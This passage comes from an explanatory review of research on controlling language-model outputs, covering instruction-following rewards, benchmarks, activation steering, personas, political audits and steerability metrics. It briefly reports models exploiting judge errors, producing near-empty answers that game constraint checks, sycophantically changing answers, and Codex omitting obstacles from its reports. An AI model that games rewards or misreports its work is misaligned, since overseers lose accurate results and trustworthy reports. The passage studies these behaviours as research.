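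Training on IFTrain can also make a model worse at hard maths. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two Qwen models on it and gave them competition problems, with up to 32 attempts at each. As training went on, the models solved fewer problems, whatever the number of attempts. They also increasingly stated an answer immediately instead of working step by step. When the researchers controlled how a response began, the chance of finding a correct answer changed, so the models had probably not lost the underlying ability.

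### Adding a judge to the reward

A program cannot check whether a notice explains how to return a kettle, but an LLM judge can. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Programs check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checks the other constraints. Each of the two checks gives a score of 1 if the response meets all the constraints it covers and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

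Suppose the shop adds "explain how to return the kettle" to its three earlier constraints. The useful notice fails the program's check because it uses "refund" only once, but it passes the judge's, so it scores 0.5. "Kettle. Refund. Refund." passes the program's check but fails the judge's, so it also scores 0.5. Only a notice that meets all four constraints scores 1, so an answer that explains nothing can no longer get the top score.

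Peng and colleagues used constraint back-translation, the method behind Crab, to make 22,000 training prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. They trained the version of Tülu 3 that had learned only from example answers, and compared the full method with partial versions of it. CFBench tests a broad range of constraint types.

| Version | IFEval (strict) | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
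| Programs and judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Training with programs alone made the model worse on CFBench. The comparison puts programs at a disadvantage, because about 78% of the constraints in the training data could be checked only by the judge.

VerIF also avoided the large loss on ordinary requests. The Tülu model's score rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval and from 78.8 to 83.4 on GSM8K. Much of this improvement may reflect a weak starting model, because the Tülu model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained started at 33.5 on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B slipped from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval, far less than the 12 points lost in the other study.

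The training data covered five broad types of constraint, but scores rose on most of IFEval's types, including some outside those five. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that skill at following constraints carries over to unseen types.

Judges take time and computing power, and they make errors. Waiting for QwQ's verdicts took about 80% of the training time. A smaller judge trained on those verdicts ran on one graphics processor instead of eight and still brought the Tülu model to 80.0 on IFEval. In a preliminary test, QwQ correctly picked the better of two responses 48.1% of the time when the worse one broke only constraints on style or content. A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit such errors.

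### What a high IFBench score means now

IFBench scores have risen a lot since 2025. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' public ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The ranking counts only the constraints an answer meets, so an answer with little substance can still get full credit.

IFBench's constraints and IFTrain are both public, and developers now routinely train on similar material. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe with 14,000 prompts, each combining two to six constraints that a program can check, and reports results on IFBench. The scores alone don't show how much of their rise comes from general skill and how much from this kind of practice, but training experiments suggest that practice accounts for much of it.

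In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B either on IFTrain or on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, where the model drafts a document and most of the reward depends on the document's content. They then tested both versions on several benchmarks, including AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which have more varied requirements written by people.

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
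|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each dataset produced a large gain on the test it resembles and almost none on the others. A 16-point rise on IFBench came with slightly lower scores on the two outside tests. LIFT-Train improved those scores, as Goldstein and colleagues emphasise, but by less than a point, which is too little to show much general skill.

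The failure to generalise is partly due to responses with too little content. During training on IFTrain, the model's median response length fell from 114 words to 28.5, and some responses contained little more than the required words. A model may have become better at following constraints in general and still fail a broader test because it no longer does the task.

The results from Yoon and colleagues support this explanation. They also scored their five set-ups of small models on nine measures from three broader benchmarks. The models improved in 14 of the 45 comparisons with verifiers alone, and in 40 with the added likelihood bonus. The constraints were the same, so practice with them did help on the broader benchmarks once the reward also protected the answer.

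Training on more varied requirements may extend control to a wider range of unseen constraints. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks with detailed checklists written by experts. On MultiChallenge, a test made by other researchers, the model's score for keeping to earlier instructions later in a conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. On AdvancedIF, its score for obeying system prompts rose by 12.4 points. The researchers note that system prompts resemble their training tasks, because both impose many requirements at once, so this gain depended partly on the test's similarity to the training tasks.

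## Which properties are easy to control, and which are hard?

Prompts have always controlled some properties better than others. In 2023, a shop could easily have prompted a model to write an optimistic notice, but rarely one of exactly twenty words. Models have improved since then, so a finding that a property is hard to control should be read with the tested model in mind.

### Comedy and counting in 2023

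In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote 288 prompts about style and structure and had GPT-3 answer each one ten times. For the style prompts, three paid workers rated how well each output fitted its prompt, from −2 to 2. Inspirational passages (1.77 on average) and dystopian stories (1.57) scored higher than humorous passages (−0.11), comedy plots (−0.23) and satire (−0.80).

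When a style was too difficult, GPT-3 tended to write about it instead of using it. Asked for humour, it wrote about funny things without being funny, and asked for a passage that would make readers angry, it wrote about anger. Results also depended on the topic. GPT-3 wrote well in a plain, functional style about writing a paper (1.67) but not about sunsets (0.27). The workers thought a comedy plot was easy to write, but their difficulty ratings across all the prompts had almost no correlation with GPT-3's scores (−0.15).

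GPT-3 was worse at following requests for an exact length. It wrote the wrong number of words, sentences or paragraphs 46% of the time when the prompt asked for five, 78% of the time for ten and every time for twenty. It usually came close, which suggests that it could control length approximately but not reliably match an exact number.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in ChatGPT, though across ten benchmarks the model controlled content well. Without examples, it used 97.3% of the required keywords, and a classifier recognised the requested sentiment in 84.5% of its texts and the requested topic in 66.4%. Five examples per category raised the topic score to 88.4%.

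To test counting, Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT the start of a sentence and asked for two to ten more words, ending with a particular one. For example, if asked for five words ending in "town", it could continue "This is a story about a young girl's" with "redemption in a small town". ChatGPT wrote the right number of words 41% of the time and met both requirements 36% of the time. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, met both 60% of the time after being trained for this task. Adding examples to ChatGPT's prompt lowered its success at counting to 37%, apparently because it copied their length.

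Meeting an exact word count is probably harder than using a keyword because a model writes from left to right. It can put the keyword anywhere, and nothing it writes afterwards changes that. But every word affects the count, and the sentence has to end naturally at exactly the right word, so the model needs to plan the ending.

Models have become much better at matching a requested style since these studies, but they took longer to improve at counting. In Ashok and Póczos's 2024 tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct was almost as good at irony as a human writer but still usually missed exact word counts, perhaps partly because of how the prompts were worded. Frontier models now score near perfect on IFEval, which includes word and sentence counts, so the failure rates from 2023 do not describe them. But many of IFEval's length constraints only set a limit, which is easier to meet than an exact count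 because far more sentences satisfy "at most twenty words" than "exactly twenty words".

### From a general intention to an exact word

"Be funny" and "write ten words" differ in subject, but also in how exactly they specify the output. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval to study the second difference. It covers three kinds of property and asks for each at three levels of detail, as in these examples:

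| Level | Language features | Sentiment | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intention | Be more redundant | Be very enthusiastic | Show autonomy |
| Manner | Restate a point straight away in other words | Use celebratory emphasis | Present decisions as one's own choice |
| Exact wording | Include "(i.e.," | Include "hooray" | Include "self-authored" |

The benchmark has 72 targets, eight of each kind at each level. A language model wrote the targets and 105 questions for each one, then reworded the questions so they did not hint at the target. For every question, it also wrote two answers that differ in as few words as possible, one that meets the target and one that does the opposite. Human annotators checked the results.

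Xu and colleagues used these questions to compare prompting with activation steering on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained to follow instructions. One prompt only described the target, and another added three pairs of good and bad answers. The simplest successful form of activation steering, DiffMean, works as follows:

1. Run the model on answers that meet the target and on answers that do not, and record its internal states at one layer.
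2. Subtract the average state for the second group from the average for the first. The result is a vector v that points from "neutral" towards, say, "enthusiastic".
3. While the model writes, replace each state h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

A second method, PCA, uses the direction in which the states vary most. A third, RePS, trains the vector on the pairs of answers. For all three methods, the researchers chose the strength for each target using a few questions that were not in the test.

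GPT-4.1 mini judged each response from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the target (C), how well it answered the question (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

This lowers the overall score more than an ordinary average would when one score is low. A response with scores of 4, 4 and 1 gets 2 instead of 3, and a response with a 0 on any of the three gets 0. The table shows the overall scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three kinds of property.

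| Method | General intention | Manner | Exact wording | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three pairs | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

The averages by level come from the paper's detailed results. The averages for activation steering are lower in the paper's text, such as 2.76 for DiffMean at the most general level, but the pattern is the same.

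Xu and colleagues report that control often degrades at finer levels, which is true mainly of activation steering. For general intentions, DiffMean and RePS did about as well as prompting, but when an exact word was required, DiffMean almost never produced it. Prompting scored near 3 at every level. Results were similar on the other two models, where the plain prompt averaged 2.90 on both, prompting with examples averaged 3.24 and 3.35, and RePS averaged about 2.2.

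A likely reason is that DiffMean pushes every token in the same direction. That suits enthusiasm, which can run throughout an answer, but not "hooray", which should appear only at one particular point. Pushing harder made answers express the target more clearly up to a point, after which they became less fluent and drifted away from the question. Even at the chosen strengths, RePS expressed redundancy and similar language features more strongly than the plain prompt in Qwen-2.5-7B (3.11 against 2.29) but answered the questions less well (3.12 against 3.98).

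The detailed results contain several exceptions:

- Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.10 with the plain prompt when it had to include exact wording from the language features group, down from 3.14 for manner. Adding examples brought it back to 3.15.
- Exact words for sentiment, such as "hooray", were harder than manner for all three models, with either kind of prompt.
- For personality, exact wording was often easier than the general intention. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.46 when the plain prompt asked for a trait such as autonomy and 3.36 when it asked for a particular word.
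- RePS beat both prompts in a few cases, such as the manner of expressing personality in Gemma-2-9B (3.48 against 3.21 and 3.27).

A more exact request is therefore not always harder to follow. Given "show autonomy", the model has to infer what autonomy would look like in an answer about, say, holiday plans, whereas it can follow "include 'self-authored'" literally. A few examples helped with general intentions and manner, but for exact wording, further examples often helped little and sometimes made results worse.

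A score of 3 is also well short of full control. With the plain prompt, Gemma-2-9B averaged 2.57 out of 4 for expressing exact sentiment words. If the judge had given 4 whenever the word appeared and 0 otherwise, the word would have been missing from about a third of the answers. A program could have checked whether the word appeared, but Xu and colleagues used the judge for all three levels. They also tested only one target at a time, in a single exchange, on fairly small models.

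A year before SteerEval, Miehling and colleagues assumed that activation steering usually influences a model more than prompting does. In SteerEval, steering had more influence only for some broad properties. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models do not have.

### How far a persona moves a model

Asking a model to show autonomy in one answer is similar to giving it a whole character. Miehling and colleagues measured how far prompts of the second kind move a model from its usual behaviour. For each of 32 traits and views, including agreeableness and the belief that the end justifies the means, they used statements that a person at either extreme might make. The system prompt began "You abide by the following principles:" and listed one or more statements from one extreme. The model then had to say whether it would make a different statement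 about the same trait. Half the questions came from each extreme, so a model that always said yes would not appear to have a strong personality.

The answers give a probability distribution for where the model stands on the trait. The steerability index compares three such distributions: the baseline without any principles, the steered one, and the one the model would have if every answer went the requested way. For the positive direction,

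index = [W(baseline, maximum) − W(steered, maximum)] / W(minimum, maximum)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The index is 0 if the prompt has no effect and negative if it moves the model the wrong way. A corresponding formula covers steering in the negative direction.

For simplicity, suppose that each distribution is a single number and a model gives the agreeable answer 80% of the time. A prompt for agreeableness raises this to 90%, so the distance to the maximum falls from 20 points to 10 and the index is 10/100, or 0.10. A prompt for disagreeableness lowers it from 80% to 30%, so the index is 50/100, or 0.50. The model looks five times as steerable towards disagreeableness, but the highest possible score towards agreeableness was 0.20. The agreeableness prompt covered half of the distance available to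 it, compared with five eighths for the disagreeableness prompt.

Miehling and colleagues found that six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft generally moved further in the negative direction than in the positive one. With a single principle in the prompt, Llama-3-8B moved an average of 0.22 upwards and 0.56 downwards, and Granite-7B moved 0.05 and 0.16. To move down by 0.56, Llama-3-8B must have started at least that far above the bottom of the scale, which left it at most 0.44 to move up. Some of the asymmetry therefore comes from where the model started, and the index does not separate this from resistance to the prompt.

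Adding principles to the prompt usually moved a model further, and more capable models needed fewer of them. But some models, most noticeably Phi-3-medium, sometimes moved back when more were added. Miehling and colleagues suggest that some models may be less responsive to added principles because of defences against jailbreaks, which can also rely on long lists of examples.

### Political positions

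Newer and larger models change their political answers a lot when a prompt gives them political views. In May 2026, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave 70 political statements to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model had to choose one of five answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", ten times without a persona and ten times with each of 12 personas. The personas described economically left, economically right, libertarian or authoritarian views in moderate, stronger or extreme terms. The models gave 63,700 answers in total.

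The researchers then calculated how much each factor contributed to the variance, a measure of how much the models' positions differed. The persona explained about 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the axis from tradition to progress. The choice of model explained less than 3% on either axis. Another 5% to 8% came from models responding differently to the same persona.

Bućan and colleagues point out that the persona's share is high partly because they chose personas that span the political range. They argue that the small share for model identity is a real finding, since a model whose answers didn't move would have stood out, but that share also depends on the choice of personas. Extreme personas increase the total variation, so a fixed difference between two models becomes a smaller part of it. In an earlier audit they cite, which kept the persona fixed and varied the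 wording of the questionnaire, the model explained more than 90% of the variation. The distances that answers moved are therefore a better measure of control than the percentages. On scales from 0 to 100, the average persona moved DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 by 24 points and Kimi K2 by 33. A persona of similar length without political content moved DeepSeek by only 4, so the length of the prompt was not the cause.

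The starting point also affects these results. Without a persona, six of the seven models were on the economic left and all seven leaned towards progress, so they had less far to go to reach the left-wing target. The extreme left-wing persona moved them 38 points on average, and the extreme right-wing one moved them 52. They still ended up closer to the left-wing target (8 points away) than to the right-wing one (11 points), so the larger move doesn't show that they were easier to push to the right.

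That explanation does not cover the axis from authority to liberty, where the models started near the middle, at about 56. The extreme authoritarian persona moved them down by 50 points, almost 90% of the distance to the end. The extreme libertarian persona moved them up by 29, about two thirds of the distance. The models seem to have followed the authoritarian persona further than the libertarian one, at least on this questionnaire.

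Stronger wording did not always have a stronger effect. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the extreme left-wing persona than under the intermediate one. Personas that combined an economic position with a view on authority were also difficult for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite stayed fairly close to their usual positions, while the other four reached all four combinations. Most models came closer to familiar pairings, such as right-wing and authoritarian, than to left-wing and authoritarian. The questionnaire may be partly responsible, because its statements can mix economics and authority.

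A centrist persona is a poor test of control. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that it left models close to their default position, near the centre of the political compass. A model can also score near the centre by avoiding the questions. In the audit by Bućan and colleagues, 38% of answers were neutral without a persona, ranging from 6% for Gemini to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Under the extreme left-wing persona, the rate fell to 2%, so the persona made the models state opinions as well as changing them.

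### Changed conduct or changed wording?

If a user wants an essay from a socialist's point of view, a persona only has to change the wording. Changing the wording isn't enough when a persona is supposed to guide decisions. For example, a shop might tell its customer-service model to be a cautious adviser. The model could then describe itself as cautious in every questionnaire and still tell a customer that a recalled kettle is safe to use one more time.

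Political questionnaires and yes-or-no questions about principles cannot reveal this, because they ask a model what it would say or believe. Separating the two requires a task in which the model has to act and the trait would affect what it does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a persona with either high agreeableness or high self-control, and compared their answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in two tasks:

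- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers record whether it changes its answer to agree.
- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when most cards win points and a few lose them.

The personas changed the models' questionnaire answers as intended. Researchers tried to predict from a model's scores whether it had been given the agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness had a large coefficient, between 3.6 and 4.4 depending on the persona's wording, while the coefficient for sycophancy was between −0.05 and 0.32. Risk-taking did not help at all in predicting whether a model had the self-control persona.

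This could be a fault of the tasks, since an agreeable person need not give up a moral opinion. Even in people, broad personality traits predict particular actions only weakly. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour each task would test, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. They then measured the correlation between these statements and behaviour across different settings and personas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

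The correlation between models' self-reported sycophancy and their behaviour was 0.47 when the questions and the task were in the same conversation, but −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. The models described themselves in much the same way both times, but their behaviour changed. Their earlier statements had evidently acted as part of the prompt, so the match did not show a lasting disposition. For honesty, measured by how well a model's confidence fitted its accuracy, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

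Personas did not restore the link between self-description and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it. When 30 different characters replaced the varied settings, the models described themselves more consistently between conversations, but the correlation with behaviour in separate conversations was only 0.09 for sycophancy and fell to 0.38 for honesty. Despite these low correlations, personas could have changed the models' behaviour in ways their self-descriptions did not predict. The earlier study tested for a change in behaviour more directly, but with only two traits. The two studies share most of their authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

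Prompts can change how a model behaves. OpenAI says that its added instructions made Codex report obstacles it had previously left out. Those instructions named the behaviour, whereas a persona names a trait and leaves the model to infer the behaviour. The shop would do better to write "Tell customers to stop using the K2 kettle immediately" than "You are a cautious adviser", and to check what the model tells customers rather than how it describes itself.

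### Results by property

The scores below use different scales and come from models of different ages, so they do not form a ranking. Results for GPT-3 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are historical.

| Property | How researchers measured it | How well prompts controlled it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, sentiment and keywords | Classifiers, and the share of keywords used | 66%, 85% and 97% without examples | ChatGPT, 2023 |
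| Humour and satire | Human ratings from −2 to 2 | −0.11 and −0.80 | GPT-3 |
| Exact number of words, from two to ten | Word count | Correct 41% of the time | ChatGPT, 2023 |
| General language features, sentiment and personality | LLM judge, 0 to 4 | 2.5 to 3.5 | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Exact wording for the same properties | LLM judge, 0 to 4 | 2.1 to 3.6 | The same three models |
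| Persona, in yes-or-no answers | Movement from the baseline, as a share of the scale | 0.05 to 0.24 in the positive direction with one principle, and usually more in the negative | Six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft |
| Political position, in fixed-choice answers | Movement from the baseline on scales of 0 to 100 | 24 to 33 points on average | Seven commercial models, May 2026 |
| Sycophancy and risk-taking under a persona | Behaviour in tasks | Little or inconsistent change | Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

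## When a prompt changes one property, what else changes?

If a shop asks a model to make its recall notice more formal, the notice may also become longer and harder to read. Researchers call these unrequested changes side effects. A test that scores only formality would count the new notice as a success, even though some customers may no longer understand it.

In *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, Chang, Wiens and colleagues (2024) blamed side effects for models' failure to produce what different users want. The same team built a more detailed test for *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026). They had models rewrite existing texts and scored four attributes of every rewrite, regardless of which ones the prompt mentioned.

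### Four measurements of a text

A fixed formula measures each attribute:

- **Reading difficulty** is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs. It equals 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.
- **Formality** is the Heylighen-Dewaele score. It takes the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, subtracts the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections, adds 100 and halves the result. The idea is that informal language relies more on words such as "it", which make sense only in context.
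- **Lexical diversity** is the average number of words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive.
- **Length** is the number of words.

To put these on a common scale, the researchers measured 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, television recaps and passages from novels. For each property, they set 0 and 1 at the ends of the middle 95% of values. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9. For length, 0 is 78 words and 1 is 1,509. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional goal-space, and a request is an arrow from the source text to the point the user wants.

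### Three scores for one rewrite

Let z₀ be the source text's point, z* the goal and ẑ the model's result. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the result:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

This gap has a part that lies along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. Miscalibration comes from the first part and means that the model changed the requested attribute by too much or too little. Orthogonality comes from the second and measures side effects:

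miscalibration = (size of the part along the request) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (size of the part at right angles) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

The first formula divides by the movement the user asked for, and the second by the movement the model actually made.

Suppose the shop cares only about formality and reading difficulty, and its notice starts at (0.3, 0.3) on those two scales, in that order. The shop wants a more formal notice that is no harder to read, at (0.7, 0.3), but the model returns one at (0.6, 0.6). In the original units, formality rose from 49 to 58, against a goal of about 60, and reading difficulty rose from roughly grade 6 to grade 9.

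- The gap between goal and result is (0.1, −0.3), so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
- The model stopped 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- It moved 0.3 in a direction nobody asked for, out of a total movement of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested direction and the direction the model actually moves. It is 0 when the two directions match, 0.71 when they are 45 degrees apart, and 1 when they are at right angles. It is also 0 when they are opposite. If a prompt asks for a more formal notice and the model makes it less formal without changing its readability, the orthogonality score is perfect, and only the miscalibration score shows the mistake.

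Miscalibration and orthogonality can both improve while the text moves further from the goal, because the two scores divide by different lengths. A result at (0.5, 0.5) has a miscalibration of 0.50, an orthogonality of 0.71 and an error of 0.28. A result at (0.7, 0.6) has a lower miscalibration of 0 and a lower orthogonality of 0.60, but a higher error of 0.30.

### Larger models changed the right amount, in the wrong direction

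The main test, called a steerability probe, pairs each of 64 source texts with 32 goals, for 2,048 requests. Each request is to change three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 on the common scale and keep the fourth the same. The researchers chose source texts that cover the goal-space evenly and drew the goals at random. Benchmarks built from real conversations contain many requests for longer, more formal text but few for shorter, more formal text, so they can miss failures on the rarer combination.

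Chang and colleagues used a program to write each prompt from a template, such as "make it slightly more formal and much longer". The program used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Before scoring, they sorted goals and results into these broad size categories, so a model did not lose points for failing to guess an exact number. In the main runs, they also told models not to change anything else, "even if it makes the rewritten text sound unnatural or otherwise awkward".

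Models still changed properties they weren't asked to change. On a single attempt, Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, at 0.718, which corresponds to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking the result at random. GPT-4.1's median error was slightly lower, at 0.429.

Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality hardly improved with size. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern.

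The figure of 0.718 overstates unrequested changes to other attributes, because orthogonality also rises when a model changes the requested attributes in the wrong proportions. If the shop asks for 0.4 more formality and 0.2 more length but gets 0.2 more formality and 0.4 more length, orthogonality is 0.60, even though no other attribute has changed. Every prompt requests three attributes, so such errors are probably common.

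Other results show more directly that attributes are entangled, meaning that a model tends to change them together. When asked to change reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B produced rewrites that tended to drift from easy and informal towards difficult and formal. It also did better when asked to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction (median error 0.404) than in opposite directions (0.535). The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed the same gap.

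Confounding in training data could explain this, since contracts and academic papers are both formal and hard to read. To look for another cause, Chang and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites and removed the variation that the source texts and instructions could explain. In the variation that remained, many correlations between attributes had the opposite sign from those in the source texts. They think this suggests that the model adds correlations of its own. However, the 64 source texts are not the model's training data, so it may still have learned those correlations in pretraining.

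### Better prompts, more attempts and more training

Chang and colleagues first tried to reduce side effects in Llama 3.1 8B by changing the prompt. They added specific suggestions, such as avoiding contractions, asked the model to plan its edits before writing, and gave goals on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding suggestions and dropping the instruction not to change anything else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. That instruction had apparently led the model to make the requested changes too weakly. Some prompts reduced orthogonality a little, but it stayed high with all of them.

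Best-of-N sampling, in which a program picks the rewrite with the lowest steering error from several attempts, worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404 and an orthogonality of 0.673, both better than any model managed in one attempt. So the model could produce better rewrites than it usually did. But each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts could not have brought the error below about 0.25. The probe took up to eight hours of processor time with 128 attempts, compared with half an hour for one.

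This method also requires a numerical goal, because the program has to calculate which rewrite is closest. The shop could measure its old notice and ask for the same reading grade, but few people could say what formality score they want.

Reinforcement learning can make good rewrites more likely on the first attempt. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,072 requests, rewarding it more when the steering error was lower. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed only one of them. The table gives average scores on 1,024 requests about texts not seen in training. These averages can't be compared with the medians from the harder four-attribute probe.

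| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the error by more than half, to well below the level achieved with best-of-128 sampling. All of the improvement came from lower miscalibration. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The paper's text reports a fall to 0.121, but its table gives that figure for best-of-128 sampling.

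The untrained model's low orthogonality is partly due to copying. In 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%), it returned the source text unchanged, which produces no side effects. Copying gives a miscalibration of 1, and the model averaged 0.986, so on average it came barely closer to the requested change than copying would have. After training, the model stopped copying and made far more of the requested changes, with side effects in about the same proportion to the total change.

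The last two rows of the table show why the reward has to cover both kinds of error. A model rewarded only for avoiding side effects nearly eliminated them, but its miscalibration of 1.463 was worse than if it had copied every text. That reward does not penalize moving much too far or in the wrong direction.

Training also narrowed the gap in average orthogonality between requests that moved both attributes in the same direction and requests that moved them in opposite directions. The score, where lower is better, rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for same-direction requests and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for opposite-direction ones. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign of more independent control, but almost all of the narrowing came from worse scores on the same-direction requests, which had been easier before training.

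In individual cases, the trained model did separate the attributes. One request was to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read. The untrained model changed "i know x from high school" to "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X, is an acquaintance", and raised the reading difficulty of the whole post from grade 6.0 to 13.2. The trained model wrote "I am acquainted with x from high school" and cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. Its version was more formal than the original and slightly easier to read, at grade 5.8. The researchers picked this example because it showed the largest improvement, so it doesn't show how the model usually performed.

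### Can the attributes change separately?

Orthogonality counts any movement away from the requested direction as an error, which is fair only if the model could have avoided that movement. Under these formulas, the model often could have. For example, joining three eight-word sentences with commas increases the average sentence length by 16 words. This raises the reading difficulty by 0.39 × 16, or about 6 grades, but leaves the formality score unchanged because the words are the same.

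Writers usually make a text more formal in other ways, though, and many of these changes affect both scores. Replacing "it" with "the kettle" removes a pronoun and adds an article and a noun, so formality rises. It also adds a word and two syllables to the sentence, so the reading grade rises too. To keep the grade steady, the writer has to offset this with a second change, as the trained model did when it shortened the sentences in the Reddit post.

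Chang and colleagues assume that every goal in the probe is achievable. Best-of-N sampling shows that better rewrites exist, but not that perfect ones do. The study did not ask skilled editors to do the same 2,048 tasks, which would have shown how much of the error is avoidable.

### Do the formulas measure what users mean?

The comma trick also reveals a weakness in the reading formula, since hardly anyone who asks for a more advanced text wants the same words with fewer full stops. A similar problem arose when the trained model was asked to make a news article about a television judge much more informal. It wrote that she was "totally getting roasted on Twitter". The slangy version scored 2.7 grades harder than the original because filler phrases had raised the average sentence length from 23 words to 33. Many readers would probably find the slangy version easier, in which case the measured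 side effect is a fault of the formula.

To check their formulas, Chang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether a source text or its rewrite was harder to read, more formal, more lexically diverse and more verbose. Its judgments matched the formulas 73.2% of the time on reading difficulty, 73.3% on formality, 67.0% on lexical diversity and 84.1% on length, where guessing would give about 50%. A word count settles which text is longer, so some of the disagreement must come from the model or the wording of its questions. Human readers would have been a better check.

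A different readability formula could also give a different answer. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), a study of student essays written with AI help, found that several formulas ranked the same groups of texts differently because each emphasises different features. Even with a good measure of effort, the result can depend on whether effort is counted per word or for the whole text. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), rewrites by language models had a higher predicted reading time per word than the human originals, but they were shorter, so their predicted total was slightly lower, at 115.6 seconds against 117.1. The rewrite might suit a customer with little time but not one who struggles with long words.

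### Should formality stay fixed?

Someone who asks for "a version for our lawyers" expects the text to become more formal as well as more difficult, and a model that kept the chatty tone would be following the request too literally. Such associations are useful for a model to learn because most requests leave much unsaid. The probe explicitly bans other changes, so unstated expectations cannot justify the ones in the main results. But the ban is an odd instruction, because nobody can rewrite a text without changing something else about it.

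Real users more often name what they want to keep. In one example that Chang and colleagues collected from public records of chatbot conversations, a user asks for a ninth-grade reading level and "engaging language that doesn't change the meaning". That user would probably accept a shift in formality, but not an altered fact.

None of the four formulas measures meaning. The researchers checked that each rewrite was still a version of its source, but the check allowed large differences and was meant to catch only texts on the wrong subject. A recall notice that promised a refund the shop does not offer would pass. Studies of activation steering often define side effects more broadly. For example, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also checks whether steering makes a model's answers less relevant, fluent or accurate.

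### Side effects in newer models

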